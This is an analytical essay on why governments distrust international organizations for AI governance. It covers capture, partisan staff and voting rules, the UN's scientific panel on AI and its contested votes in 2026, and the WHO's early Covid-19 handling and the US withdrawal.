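# Distrust of International Organizations in AI Governance: Capture, Staffing and Voting Rules

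## How international organizations decide, and three reasons for distrusting them

An international organization is a body that governments create by agreement, usually a treaty, to handle some matter jointly. The United Nations (UN) is the best known. Others have narrower tasks, such as the World Health Organization (WHO) or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants. There is no comparable agency for artificial intelligence (AI). The UN has a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a recurring meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither can give orders. Some researchers and officials want to create a body that could license AI developers, inspect their data centres or forbid dangerous work.

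Governments that resist an international body for AI give three main reasons. A rival state or bloc could capture the body, controlling its decisions in ways that go against the purpose its members agreed on. Its staff could serve their home governments. And states that build no advanced AI could outvote the few that do, chiefly the United States and China. All three are claims about how international organizations work in practice, and each depends on the details of how they are set up.

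### Assembly, board and secretariat

A typical organization has an assembly of all its members, which meets about once a year and settles broad policy. A smaller council or board meets more often and supervises the work between assemblies. The secretariat, the permanent staff under a director-general or secretary-general, does the work. Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly seats every member (193 today) and the Security Council seats fifteen, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The IAEA has a General Conference of all members and a 35-member board, on which some seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology.

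Members write most of the General Assembly's agenda. Any member can raise a question and propose a draft resolution, which normally goes first to a committee on which every member sits and then to the full Assembly. In specialized agencies, the board often prepares the agenda and the secretariat writes the first drafts, so they can influence a decision long before anyone votes on it.

International organizations choose their heads under different rules. The General Assembly appoints the UN Secretary-General, but only on the recommendation of the Security Council, where any permanent member can block a candidate. The WHO's assembly appoints its director-general by a two-thirds majority, and the IAEA's board elects its own by the same margin. Both thresholds come from Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough research note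 by a self-described non-expert who took much of the information from conversations with language models. The note is useful as an overview but is weak evidence for any single rule.

UN members fund the organization in shares that the General Assembly sets. For 2026 the Assembly adopted a regular budget of $3.45 billion without a vote, after delegates had defeated one Russian and one Cuban amendment, as the UN (2025) reported. Paying a larger share doesn't give a member extra votes. A state that falls two full years behind loses its vote unless the Assembly excuses it. On 12 February 2026, according to the UN (2026), Ghana, Togo and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had just paid enough to get back under that limit. Members can also exert power by paying late, a form of pressure that voting records don't show. They owed a record $1.57 billion at the end of 2025, and the Secretary-General warned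 that cash could run out by July, according to the UN's *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary) Approves Five Texts, Defers Action* (2026).

### Five ways of counting

Under consensus, the chair asks whether anyone objects and, if nobody does, declares the text adopted. *What Consensus?* (Gould, 2016) coded the decision rules of 219 organizations and found a widespread and abrupt rise in this practice. One explanation is that states which expect to lose formal votes, including strong ones, press for consensus so that others have to bargain with them. A lone objector's power depends on the organization's underlying voting rule. In the General Assembly, an objector can only force a recorded vote, which makes each state's choice public. In March 2026, the resolution on International Coffee Day passed by 150 to 1 with one abstention, according to the Swiss foreign ministry's list of votes,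 *abstimmungsverhalten der CH in der 80 UNO GV* (2026). In NATO, which decides by unanimity, one such objection would have blocked the text.

How often the General Assembly decides by consensus varies by subject. In the 2024 session, only eight of the 39 resolutions sent up by its economic committee, the Second Committee, went to a recorded vote, according to the UN's *General Assembly Takes Action on Second Committee Reports by Adopting 39 Resolutions*. A year later, the disarmament committee held recorded votes on 49 of 63 texts (UN, 2025).

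The General Assembly ordinarily decides by a simple majority of members "present and voting", which excludes abstentions. On 25 November 2026 its Second Committee approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Only 136 votes counted, so 69 were enough. The 79 states in favour made up about 41 per cent of the UN's membership. Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026), citing the Russian agency TASS, gives 42 abstentions, which does not affect the result.

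Article 18 of the Charter requires a two-thirds majority of members present and voting on "important questions", which include the budget, recommendations on peace and security, the election of Council members and the expulsion of a state. Under that rule, the Russian draft would have needed 91 of the 136 votes and would have failed by twelve. Forty-six opponents would have been enough to block it, and there were 57. A supermajority rule therefore protects a large minority but does little for a state that is almost alone in its opposition.

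Weighted voting gives members unequal votes, for example based on how much money they pay in. The International Monetary Fund does this with a formula that measures the size of members' economies. In ITER, the international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, the European Union holds 45.6 per cent of the votes, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States hold 9.1 per cent each. If a simple majority of weighted votes were enough, the EU and any one partner (54.7 per cent) could outvote the other five (45.5 per cent). ITER's members prevent this by requiring unanimity for the most important decisions, including the budget and the choice of a director-general.

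A veto lets one member stop a decision however the rest vote. A decision of the Security Council needs nine votes out of fifteen, with no permanent member voting against. A proposal therefore fails if one permanent member opposes it and the other fourteen members support it, but it passes if all five permanent members and four elected members support it and the other six oppose it. The Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, but by long practice an abstention by one of them does not block a decision.

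International organizations have no standard voting rule. Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, collected data on the voting rules of 266 organizations. Forethought summarizes the post-war pattern as about 45 per cent majority voting, 35 per cent unanimity and 20 per cent weighted votes. Unanimity makes it safe for states to join but hard for the organization to act. Majority voting makes it easier to act but riskier to join, and weighted voting reassures strong states at the expense of weak ones. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, conclude that every existing system is unsatisfactory. They attribute this less to great-power politics than to the unsolved problem of designing a rule that allows efficient decisions and still protects each member's legitimate interests.

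States can also protect themselves by keeping the right to leave. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied organizations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses were more common where members decide by majority or weighted vote than where they decide unanimously. They interpret these clauses as insurance for weak states, which cannot count on steering the organization later.

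### What a decision can compel

Hooghe et al. (2017), in *International Authority*, define political authority as the power to make collective decisions "based on a recognized obligation to obey". The UN General Assembly has little authority by that definition. Article 10 of the UN Charter lets it "make recommendations" to members, but they are not obliged to follow them. Its binding powers are mostly internal, over the budget, elections and membership. According to Forethought, the powerful states of 1945 foresaw that the majority would outvote them, so they made sure that the Assembly's resolutions would not be binding.

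States still fight over the wording of texts that have no legal force. In the 2024 session the United States tried to restore a phrase from an earlier UN agreement, the Global Digital Compact, to a text on digital technology, and lost by 57 votes to 107 with five abstentions, according to the UN's *Second Committee Approves 15 Resolutions, Including on Achieving Gender Equality*. Neither side would have gone to a vote over the paragraph if it had no value. Agreed language returns in later texts, and a harmless forum can be the first step toward a stronger one. The United States gave a reason of this kind when it voted against a resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one in 2024. It said the text risked starting down a path to "centralized control over a critical technology", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

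The Security Council is the only UN organ that can give binding orders to every member. Members agree under Article 25 of the UN Charter to carry out its decisions, and it can order them to cut off trade or communications with a country and can authorize force. But the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, each hold a veto, so the Council cannot bind either of them against its will. Judgments of the International Court of Justice bind the parties to a case, but if the loser ignores the judgment, the winner's recourse is to the same Security Council.

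Inspection is a separate power. The IAEA can send inspectors into nuclear facilities and report their findings to its board, which can refer a violation to the Security Council. The agency itself does not punish violators, but its inspectors see things that governments would prefer to hide, so the loyalty of staff matters even in a body that cannot issue orders.

### The promise of neutral staff

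Under Article 100 of the UN Charter, the Secretary-General and the staff may not "seek or receive instructions from any government", and member states agree not to try to influence them. Article 101 makes efficiency, competence and integrity the "paramount consideration" in hiring, with "due regard" to recruiting from as many parts of the world as possible. Merit therefore ranks above geography, though a government that wants more of its nationals in senior posts will naturally stress geography.

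Article 100 sets no penalty of its own, and it cannot stop a home state from putting pressure on an official through family, pension or career prospects. Secondment makes the problem worse because the government lends an official to the organization but remains the employer. The official's next promotion may therefore depend on the government whose instructions the Charter forbids the official to receive.

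### The three objections as arguments

The argument from capture assumes that an AI body would hold a power worth having, such as access to secrets or the right to halt a project. It also assumes that a rival could gain control of the body through votes, money or the choice of its head, and would use that control against the agreed purpose. Speakers often leave out the last premise, that the other members could neither reverse this nor leave without unacceptable losses. The United States raised this objection in February 2026, when its delegate refused to cede authority to bodies that "may be influenced by authoritarian regimes" (AP 2026).

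Some influence is easy to find in any organization, so it proves little. Strong evidence of capture would be a decision that breaks the organization's own rules in one state's favour, together with signs of how that state obtained it. The charge is weaker if the organization rules against the state said to control it on an issue that state cares about, or if an election removes the leadership that state favours.

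The objection about staff applies even if the board has not been captured. Its premises are that officials decide things no vote controls, such as which experts to consult, what a draft contains, and what an inspector writes down or copies, and that some officials will serve their home government when it asks. It also assumes that neither Article 100 nor internal discipline will stop them in time. Proof would be instructions from that government, leaked files, or rulings that change with the nationality of the person in charge. An official's nationality alone is not evidence of disloyalty. A decision against an official's home government is evidence against the objection, which is also weaker wherever several people of different nationalities must approve the same finding.

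In an assembly of 193 states with one vote each, the United States and China together hold about one per cent of the votes. If the majority passes a binding rule they oppose, such as a duty to share technology, they will have to comply or leave. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on controls built into AI chips, describes a voting majority that slows down one type of chip because a single state relies on it. Any major state without enough votes to block such a rule would have reason to demand a de facto veto. The paper also allows that states might want a supermajority to be able to restrain any one of them if they feared a concentration of power and did not know which state would gain it.

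The second premise, that the majority and the AI powers want different things, is the weak one. China, India and Brazil voted for the Russian draft of November 2026, while the United States and the European Union objected. The split was not between states that build advanced AI and states that do not. The objection would have more support if both leading AI powers repeatedly lost votes together on matters that cost them money or security. Defeats on recommendations would be weaker evidence.

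### Bias and defeat

Many complaints about international organizations confuse bias, where a body bends its rules or treats like cases differently, with a decision that follows the rules but that the complaining state dislikes. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the body would have decided the same way if the two sides had swapped places.

The November vote looks like the second situation. Washington argued that the draft favoured certain technologies and approaches, the EU that it prejudged a separate UN process, and Canada that the procedure was wrong. These criticisms concern the text and its timing, and none amounts to a claim that the committee miscounted or that the chair took sides. Russia's deputy envoy accused Western states of using tricks to delay important decisions, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН*.

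Governments' positions also depend on who wrote the resolution. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes Russia, Iran, North Korea and Belarus as consistently opposing Assembly resolutions on AI. But Russia wrote the 2026 draft, Belarus and North Korea co-sponsored it, and Iran voted for it. They would hardly have backed it if they distrusted the UN's competence over AI as such.

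The distinction matters because bias calls for disclosure, recusal and better control of staff, while a state that loses fairly needs a blocking vote, a narrower mandate for the body or a way out. Complaints are also a poor measure of bias, since losers have reason to complain even when a decision is fair, and winners have none even when it is biased.

The cases bear on the objections unevenly:

| Case | Main objection | Question to ask of it |
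|---|---|---|
| The UN's AI panel | Outvoting | Did the majority impose anything on those who voted no? |
| WHO | Capture | Did it defer to China, and through what channel? |
| UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency | Outvoting | What did the United States gain or lose by leaving? |
| UN Human Rights Council | Capture by a bloc | Do governments with poor records change its decisions? |
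| Interpol, the police organization | Capture | Can one government turn a shared system against its critics? |
| UN agencies under nationals of rival states | Partisan staff | Do decisions follow the head's passport? |
| Weapons inspectorates | Partisan staff, outvoting | Who gets the information, and who can stop a finding? |
| Western-led AI forums | Capture, as Beijing and Moscow see it | Does the complaint hold when the rival is Western? |
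| China's World AI Cooperation Organization | All three | Does its treaty guard against its founder? |

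## The UN's scientific panel on AI: how its members were chosen and who voted against it

An advisory body that UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up in 2023 proposed an international scientific panel to give governments impartial knowledge about AI, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Governments took up the idea in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and on 26 August 2025 the General Assembly created the Panel and the Global Dialogue in resolution 79/325. Two recorded votes have followed, one on the Panel's members and one on a Russian text about its work, and the United States lost both.

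### The founding resolution

The Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms under the UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and publish one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They can also publish shorter briefs on particular topics. Military AI is outside their remit.

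The Panel elects two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views, but the resolution gives governments no right to approve or amend the Panel's report. The co-chairs then present the report at the Global Dialogue, which meets once a year for up to two days, alternately in Geneva and New York. The Dialogue has its own two co-chairs, who write a summary of each meeting, so governments don't have to negotiate a closing text.

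Several rules are meant to stop any one government or company from filling the Panel with its own people. The Secretary-General must launch an open call with published criteria and recommend 40 people for the General Assembly to appoint. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and nobody employed by the UN system may join. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. Members serve "in their personal capacity", not as representatives of their country or employer.

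Governments argued hard over how much influence to keep over the Panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the bargaining in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His side wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration, and a bigger role in nominating experts. Western and other rich states opposed any channel for government influence. The resolution leaves the choice of names with the Secretary-General, who must give "due consideration" to nominations from member states. That phrase is probably what remains of the developing countries' demand.

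The states most worried about political interference got most of what they asked for on paper, but governments that dislike the AI panel's report can ignore it, because nobody has to approve it. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, governments help to define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers. That slows the work (a full cycle takes six to seven years) and opens it to political haggling, but governments find it harder to dismiss a summary they have approved.

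Governments also distrusted the UN's own agencies. According to Oweke, these agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, and some lobby governments to strengthen their own position. Member states therefore wanted the UN to handle only administration and logistics, and they refused to give that work to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies alone. The resolution divides the work among many agencies in a working group and provides no new money.

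Resolution 79/325 has gaps that matter for the objection about partisan staff. Panel members are not UN staff, so Article 100 of the Charter does not cover them, and the resolution does not forbid them to take instructions from a government. It asks them to commit to scientific independence and integrity, but there is no procedure for removing a member who breaks that commitment. There are also no rules for writing reports or settling disagreements. Oweke attributes the vagueness to political expediency, because governments could not agree on more detail.

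The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, according to the UN General Assembly's own record. At the same meeting, the United States demanded a recorded vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it, losing 114 to 1 with 19 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, which reports that vote, mentions no American objection to the AI text. Letting a resolution through without a vote is weaker than supporting it, but the United States could easily have opposed the Panel's mandate and did not.

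### From 2,600 candidates to 40

Guterres opened the call for candidates in October 2025, and more than 2,600 people applied, about 65 for each seat. According to *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, the applications were reviewed by the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, UNESCO, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which coordinates telecommunications standards. Governments had declined to trust the Office with the panel's secretariat, but it still helped screen the members.

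The UN announced the 40 names on 4 February 2026, according to UN News' *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026). The Assembly voted eight days later.

AP identified the two Americans as Vipin Kumar, a University of Minnesota professor who works on data mining and high-performance computing, and Martha Palmer, a retired University of Colorado linguist. The two Chinese members are Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian, a cloud-computing specialist at the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Andrei Neznamov, an expert on AI regulation and ethics, comes from Russia. Most of the 40 members are AI specialists, but the panel also includes Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

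The Panel keeps to the limit of two members per nationality for the United States and China, but nationality is a poor measure of where influence might come from. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company. The two American members, Kumar and Palmer, are both academics, so if AP and Oweke are right, those four hold other passports. The Panel would then have six members with an American nationality or employer, only two of whom count toward the limit for the United States. The limit on shared affiliations applies to companies, but it allows two people from each.

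The posts are also unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*. Members therefore depend on their employers for income. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, lists members from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organizations. A member on a government payroll is in much the same position as a seconded official. Paying members would reduce this dependence but not end it, since most would still return to their old jobs after three years.

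### The vote of 12 February 2026

The Assembly would normally appoint an agreed list quickly, but the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. European and Asian allies of the United States voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and to stop trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that she said will decide economic and strategic competition. AP reported that, along with her remark about authoritarian regimes, she criticized the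 "non-transparent way" in which the UN chose the members.

Uruguay replied on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, the developing countries' negotiating bloc, and regretted that anyone had called a vote. Cyprus spoke for the European Union and 15 other states, including Canada, Australia, Israel and South Korea. Cyprus welcomed the Panel and asked the members to protect its scientific independence, on which its legitimacy would depend. Guterres presented the Panel as a way for countries with little technology of their own to take part in the debate on an equal footing. None of them replied in detail to Lovelace's complaint about the selection.

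Ukraine abstained because of one candidate, Neznamov. Its delegate supported the Panel, and Ukraine was one of the 15 states that had joined the EU's statement. But he had "serious reservations" about Neznamov, who he said had close links with Russian state institutions and a management role at a leading state-owned bank. This was the most specific allegation in the debate. A job at a state bank would count as a professional interest under the resolution, so Neznamov had to disclose it, but disclosing an interest doesn't disqualify a candidate. Because the vote covered the whole list, Ukraine could not oppose him without opposing the other 39 candidates.

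Overreach is the weakest of the American charges. The Panel summarizes research and cannot regulate anything, and the United States had let its mandate pass without a vote less than six months earlier. The UN's work on AI might still grow into regulation, and the resolution contains a step in that direction. In 2027 the co-chairs of the second Dialogue are to hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. Those will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. However, this concern is about where the Dialogue could lead and gives no reason to reject the Panel's 40 scientists.

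The complaint about opaque selection has more merit. The criteria, the names and the list of reviewing bodies are public. The resolution also calls for donations to the Panel to be public, but it does not oblige the UN to publish the reviewers' assessments or the candidates' declarations of interest. Outsiders therefore have no right to know why one applicant was chosen over another, or what Neznamov declared. Even the Group of 77 (2026), which backed the list, said that the selection should be transparent, inclusive and merit-based but credited Guterres only with broad geographical representation. Mexico, by contrast, praised the "profound sense of reflection and diligence" behind the choice. Such secrecy is common in recruitment and protects unsuccessful applicants, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the charge that politics influenced the list.

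The membership figures give little support to the claim about authoritarian influence. China's two members make up 5 per cent of the Panel, and adding Neznamov brings the total to 7.5 per cent. These three members could not push a finding through against the rest. They might be able to hold one up if the Panel works by consensus and a few members refuse to accept a sentence on, say, state surveillance. The resolution doesn't specify how the Panel decides. The United Kingdom raised this point after the vote. Its delegate urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures. A published rule that lets a majority issue a finding and the minority record its dissent would remove most of the power that two or three members could have.

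Governments can also influence the Panel through its agenda. China's delegate asked it to treat capacity-building, meaning help for poorer countries to develop and use AI, as a "core issue". The Group of 77 wanted the Panel's advice to support access to AI, and also called for technology transfer and access to data. A government that wants the Panel to spend more of its limited time on such subjects, and less on the dangers of the most advanced systems, can say so openly in the Assembly twice a year. The United States can lobby in the same way.

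At the same sitting, the Assembly appointed an American, Paul Hanna, without a vote to the Joint Inspection Unit, which investigates waste and mismanagement across the UN system. The United States was therefore rejecting the UN's authority over AI in February while still taking part in UN appointments.

### What the Panel has published

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026, with Guterres attending in New York, and met in person in Madrid in April. Its co-chairs briefed the Assembly on 19 June, as automatically recorded in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The Panel launched a preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after the Assembly appointed its members. The report was on the programme of the first Global Dialogue in Geneva five days later, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI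 Governance* (2026).

This is very fast for 40 people with other jobs. Speed keeps the work relevant in a field that changes monthly, but it leaves little time for outside review, one of the main protections against bias. Oweke warns that the Panel's shorter briefs will receive even less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

There is so far little evidence of bias in either direction. The United States and Ukraine complained in February, before the Panel had written anything, so their complaints could only concern its mandate and members. By November, the preliminary report had been available to governments for almost five months. EconoTimes reports objections in that month's debate to Russia's wording and timing, but none that the Panel had slanted its findings. That is mildly reassuring, but the debate was about a different text and the Panel's first report was only preliminary.

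Since the Panel reviews existing research, bias would show mostly in what it leaves out. A report that discussed corporate surveillance at length but government surveillance in one sentence would be suspicious, given what Lovelace feared. So would a report that passed over harms caused by the firms that employ four Panel members. Independent researchers can test for both by comparing the report's references with the published literature, without access to the Panel's files.

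### Russia's draft and the vote of November 2026

In November Russia brought the Panel back to the Assembly's Second Committee with a 13-point draft. Russia's UN mission gave its title as "Support for the functioning" of the Panel and the Global Dialogue. Burkina Faso and Nicaragua joined Belarus and North Korea as co-sponsors. According to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the draft opposed the monopolization of AI by a small group of countries and corporations, called for wider access for developing countries and excluded military uses. Kommersant reported that it also included a clause on protecting human rights throughout the life of an AI system.

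Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy envoy, told Sputnik that his side had deliberately kept the text free of political overtones. In the same interview he described its supporters as countries that did not want "a handful of states and corporations" to dictate their digital future, a phrase the United States could reasonably have taken to include itself.

The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes reported 47 abstentions, a figure it took from the UN's press release, while Russian media reported 42. The figure of 47 is much more likely because it brings the total to 183 delegations, the same number that voted on a text about sand and dust storms at the same meeting and one fewer than voted on a trade resolution. With 42 abstentions, the total would be only 178. The trade resolution also drew 47 abstentions, so the figure could have been copied from it by mistake, but the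 totals make that unlikely.

The committee voted on 24 November, although the UN press release is dated 25 November. Russia's mission dated the vote to the 24th, and Sputnik published its report at 04:49 GMT on the 25th, when it was still late evening on the 24th in New York.

Delegations' reasons varied more than the vote count suggests. The United Kingdom said the vote showed a lack of consensus. Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected mainly on procedural grounds, and Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay also voted no. Russia denied that its draft would create duplicate processes. Cuba defended the right of developing countries to help set the rules. Mexico voted yes but asked governments to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given to the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part properly in the second Dialogue,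 a problem that neither the Russian text nor its opponents had addressed.

Most of the states that voted no had supported the Panel in February. The EU had welcomed its members and then opposed a resolution whose stated purpose was to support them. So the 57 votes against Russia's draft were not votes against the Panel, and the 79 in favor did not endorse everything the Panel does. Who wrote a resolution, and when, probably mattered as much as its contents. Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ* (2026) reports that 140 countries supported China's resolution of July 2024, which also asked for wider access to AI for developing countries. That is 61 more than voted for Russia's draft, but Vedomosti doesn't explain how the 140 gave their support, so the two figures may measure different things.

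The full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December 2026.

### Were the AI powers outvoted?

The three decisions look like this when set side by side.

| Decision | Yes, no, abstained | Yes as share of yes and no votes | Yes as share of all 193 members | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating the Panel and the Dialogue, August 2025 | No vote | – | – | Did not ask for a vote | Did not ask for a vote |
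| Appointing the members, February 2026 | 117, 2, 2 | 98% | 61% | No | Yes |
| Russia's draft, November 2026 | 79, 57, 47 | 58% | 41% | No | Yes |

Russia could present its 58 per cent in the November result as a clear majority, and its opponents could point to the 41 per cent. The February vote was less complete than its margin suggests, because 72 states, more than a third of the membership, did not take part. The roll call does not show whether they were absent by accident or chose to avoid annoying one side.

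The United States was outvoted twice. Neither vote divided states with advanced AI from those without it, because the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, were on opposite sides both times. In February the United States lost to its allies as well as its rivals. In November most of those allies sided with it, but Egypt and Qatar joined China, India and Brazil in voting yes, Nakanune.ru reported.

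The developing countries do not vote as a unit either. Their bloc has 134 members, or 69 per cent of the UN. If they all voted together, they could win any vote in the Assembly, including those that need a two-thirds majority, which takes at most 129 votes. In November, 79 countries voted yes, including Russia and Belarus, which are not in the bloc. At least 57 of the bloc's members therefore abstained, voted no or stayed away.

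The outvoted countries also suffered very little. Neither decision obliges the United States to follow the Panel's advice, share technology or give anyone access to American data centres. Two Americans sit on the Panel regardless of their government's view of it. The only cost the United States cannot avoid is its share of the UN budget that pays for the Panel's administrative support, which the founding resolution requires the UN to provide from existing resources.

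The votes support a more modest worry, that a majority can keep returning to the subject until a recommendation becomes regular practice and then an institution. The Group of 77 has said it would like such an institution to deliver technology transfer, affordable finance and fair access to data. A binding rule on any of these would place a considerable burden on frontier states, and might also burden China, which now sides with the bloc and has founded its own AI organization.

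In February, only a voting rule that included a veto for the United States would have satisfied it. The vote was 117 to 2, so a two-thirds requirement would have made no difference. Requiring the consent of every frontier state would have stopped the Panel, but it would also have let one government overrule its closest allies on a list of unpaid advisers. In November, a two-thirds requirement would have protected the 57 opponents without giving the AI powers any special privilege.

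The question will come up again at the Assembly's 2027–28 session, when members review the Global Digital Compact and may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue, and on what terms. Under Article 18 of the Charter, the Assembly can decide by simple majority that further kinds of question need a two-thirds vote. If the same states voted as they did in November, the 57 would have to win over twelve of the 79, or 23 of the 47 that abstained, to get that simple majority.

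## The World Health Organization: the charge of deference to China and the US exit

The UN's AI panel works from published research, which no government can withhold. The WHO depends more on governments, because its job includes warning the world about outbreaks and the government where an outbreak starts usually has the first facts. The Trump administration says that in early 2020 the WHO deferred to one such government, China, and that Americans died as a result. The administration gave this as a main reason for withdrawing the US from the WHO in January 2026.

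### The charge, from January 2020

The WHO received the first reports of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, China, on 31 December 2019. In a reply to Washington, reproduced in HIFA's *WHO statement on notification of withdrawal of the United States* (2026), it says that it immediately asked China for more information and activated its emergency system. Three Chinese government laboratories had sequenced the virus by 3 January, but China released the genome only on 11 January, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Officials Faced ‘Considerable Frustration’ With China’s Delays*. China also withheld detailed patient data for at least two weeks.

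The WHO publicly praised China throughout January 2020. The Associated Press' *China delayed releasing coronavirus info, frustrating WHO* reports that it thanked the government for sharing the genome "immediately" and called its commitment to transparency "very impressive, and beyond words". On 14 January the WHO wrote on Twitter that preliminary Chinese investigations had found "no clear evidence" of human-to-human transmission. The same day, WHO epidemiologist Maria Van Kerkhove told reporters that limited transmission was possible. China confirmed human-to-human transmission on 20 January. The tweet attributed the finding to the Chinese authorities but did not mention that WHO officials thought China was sharing too little information to judge.

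The WHO's highest level of alarm was then a "public health emergency of international concern". The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, decides whether to declare one after hearing from a committee of outside experts. The committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January, so he waited. He met President Xi Jinping in Beijing on 28 January and declared the emergency two days later. The WHO points out that countries outside China had by then reported fewer than 100 cases and no deaths.

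Taiwan is part of the charge because Beijing claims the island and keeps it out of the WHO. Taiwan attended the WHO's assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, when its government was on better terms with Beijing, and has not been invited since. According to the Taiwanese report *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026), Jim O'Neill, the US deputy health secretary, said that Taiwan had warned of the Wuhan pneumonia at the end of 2019 and that the WHO ignored it. Taiwan's email of 31 December asked the WHO for information and mentioned that Wuhan had isolated patients. A doctor should have taken the isolation as a sign of an infectious disease, but the email didn't say that the virus was spreading between people.

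The last part of the charge concerns the search for the virus's origin. The mission terms that the WHO negotiated with Beijing left the first studies to Chinese scientists and gave China a say in the choice of foreign experts. KFF's *At WHA, U.S. Criticizes WHO Efforts To Investigate Coronavirus Animal Origins* reports that in November 2020 an American health official complained that the WHO had not shared the criteria for the mission with other countries. The team of 17 foreign and 17 Chinese experts worked in Wuhan in early 2021, and its joint report called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely".

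### What the reviews found

In May 2020 the WHO's members asked for an independent review of the response to Covid-19. Tedros appointed Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, to lead it. Their Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response reported in May 2021. It concluded that the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by the emergency committee's first meeting on 22 January, eight days before the WHO declared one. It also found that the WHO could have told countries to assume that the virus was spreading between people until someone showed otherwise.

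The Independent Panel blamed governments at least as much as the WHO. Most of them waited through February 2020 to see what would happen, even though the WHO had already issued its highest alert. The Panel also criticized the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting outbreaks, for slowing the WHO down. It recommended that the WHO be able to publish information on outbreaks without a government's approval and send investigators at short notice. It also proposed a single seven-year term for the director-general, so that the director-general could offend governments without worrying about re-election.

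In June 2025, the WHO's own advisory group on the origins of new pathogens reported that the available evidence on Covid-19 pointed towards a spillover from animals. It could not rule out a laboratory leak because it lacked the information to investigate one. The group had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail on the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and records of the work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories, but China did not provide them.

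The first review found that the WHO was slow and too cautious in what it told the world, and the second, by a body that answers to Tedros, found that China withheld important evidence. These findings support parts of the American complaint, but neither review found that China gave the WHO orders.

### Capture or weakness?

A more ordinary explanation for the praise is that the WHO has a strong reason to flatter a government whose data it needs. The regulations require governments to report serious outbreaks, but the WHO cannot enter a country without permission or punish one that fails to report.

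The Associated Press obtained recordings of internal WHO meetings that support this explanation. In the week of 6 January 2020, officials complained privately that China was not sharing enough data to assess how well the virus spread between people, according to the Washington Examiner's *Recordings show WHO officials fumed about China’s transparency about coronavirus*. The recordings suggest that they praised China in public to "coax more information out of the government". Officials working for Beijing would have had little reason to complain in private. Still, the recordings cover only some meetings, and officials below Tedros may have been more frustrated than he was.

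The WHO's later conduct is stronger evidence against capture. On the day the joint report on origins came out, Tedros said that the team had struggled to get raw data and that the laboratory theory needed further investigation. In July 2021 he proposed audits of laboratories in Wuhan, which China refused. Few subjects matter more to Beijing than the origin of the virus, and the WHO repeatedly contradicted the Chinese government on it. Tedros may have spoken up only when it was too late to slow the pandemic and his own reputation was at risk, but a captured organization would have been more likely to accept the joint report without objection.

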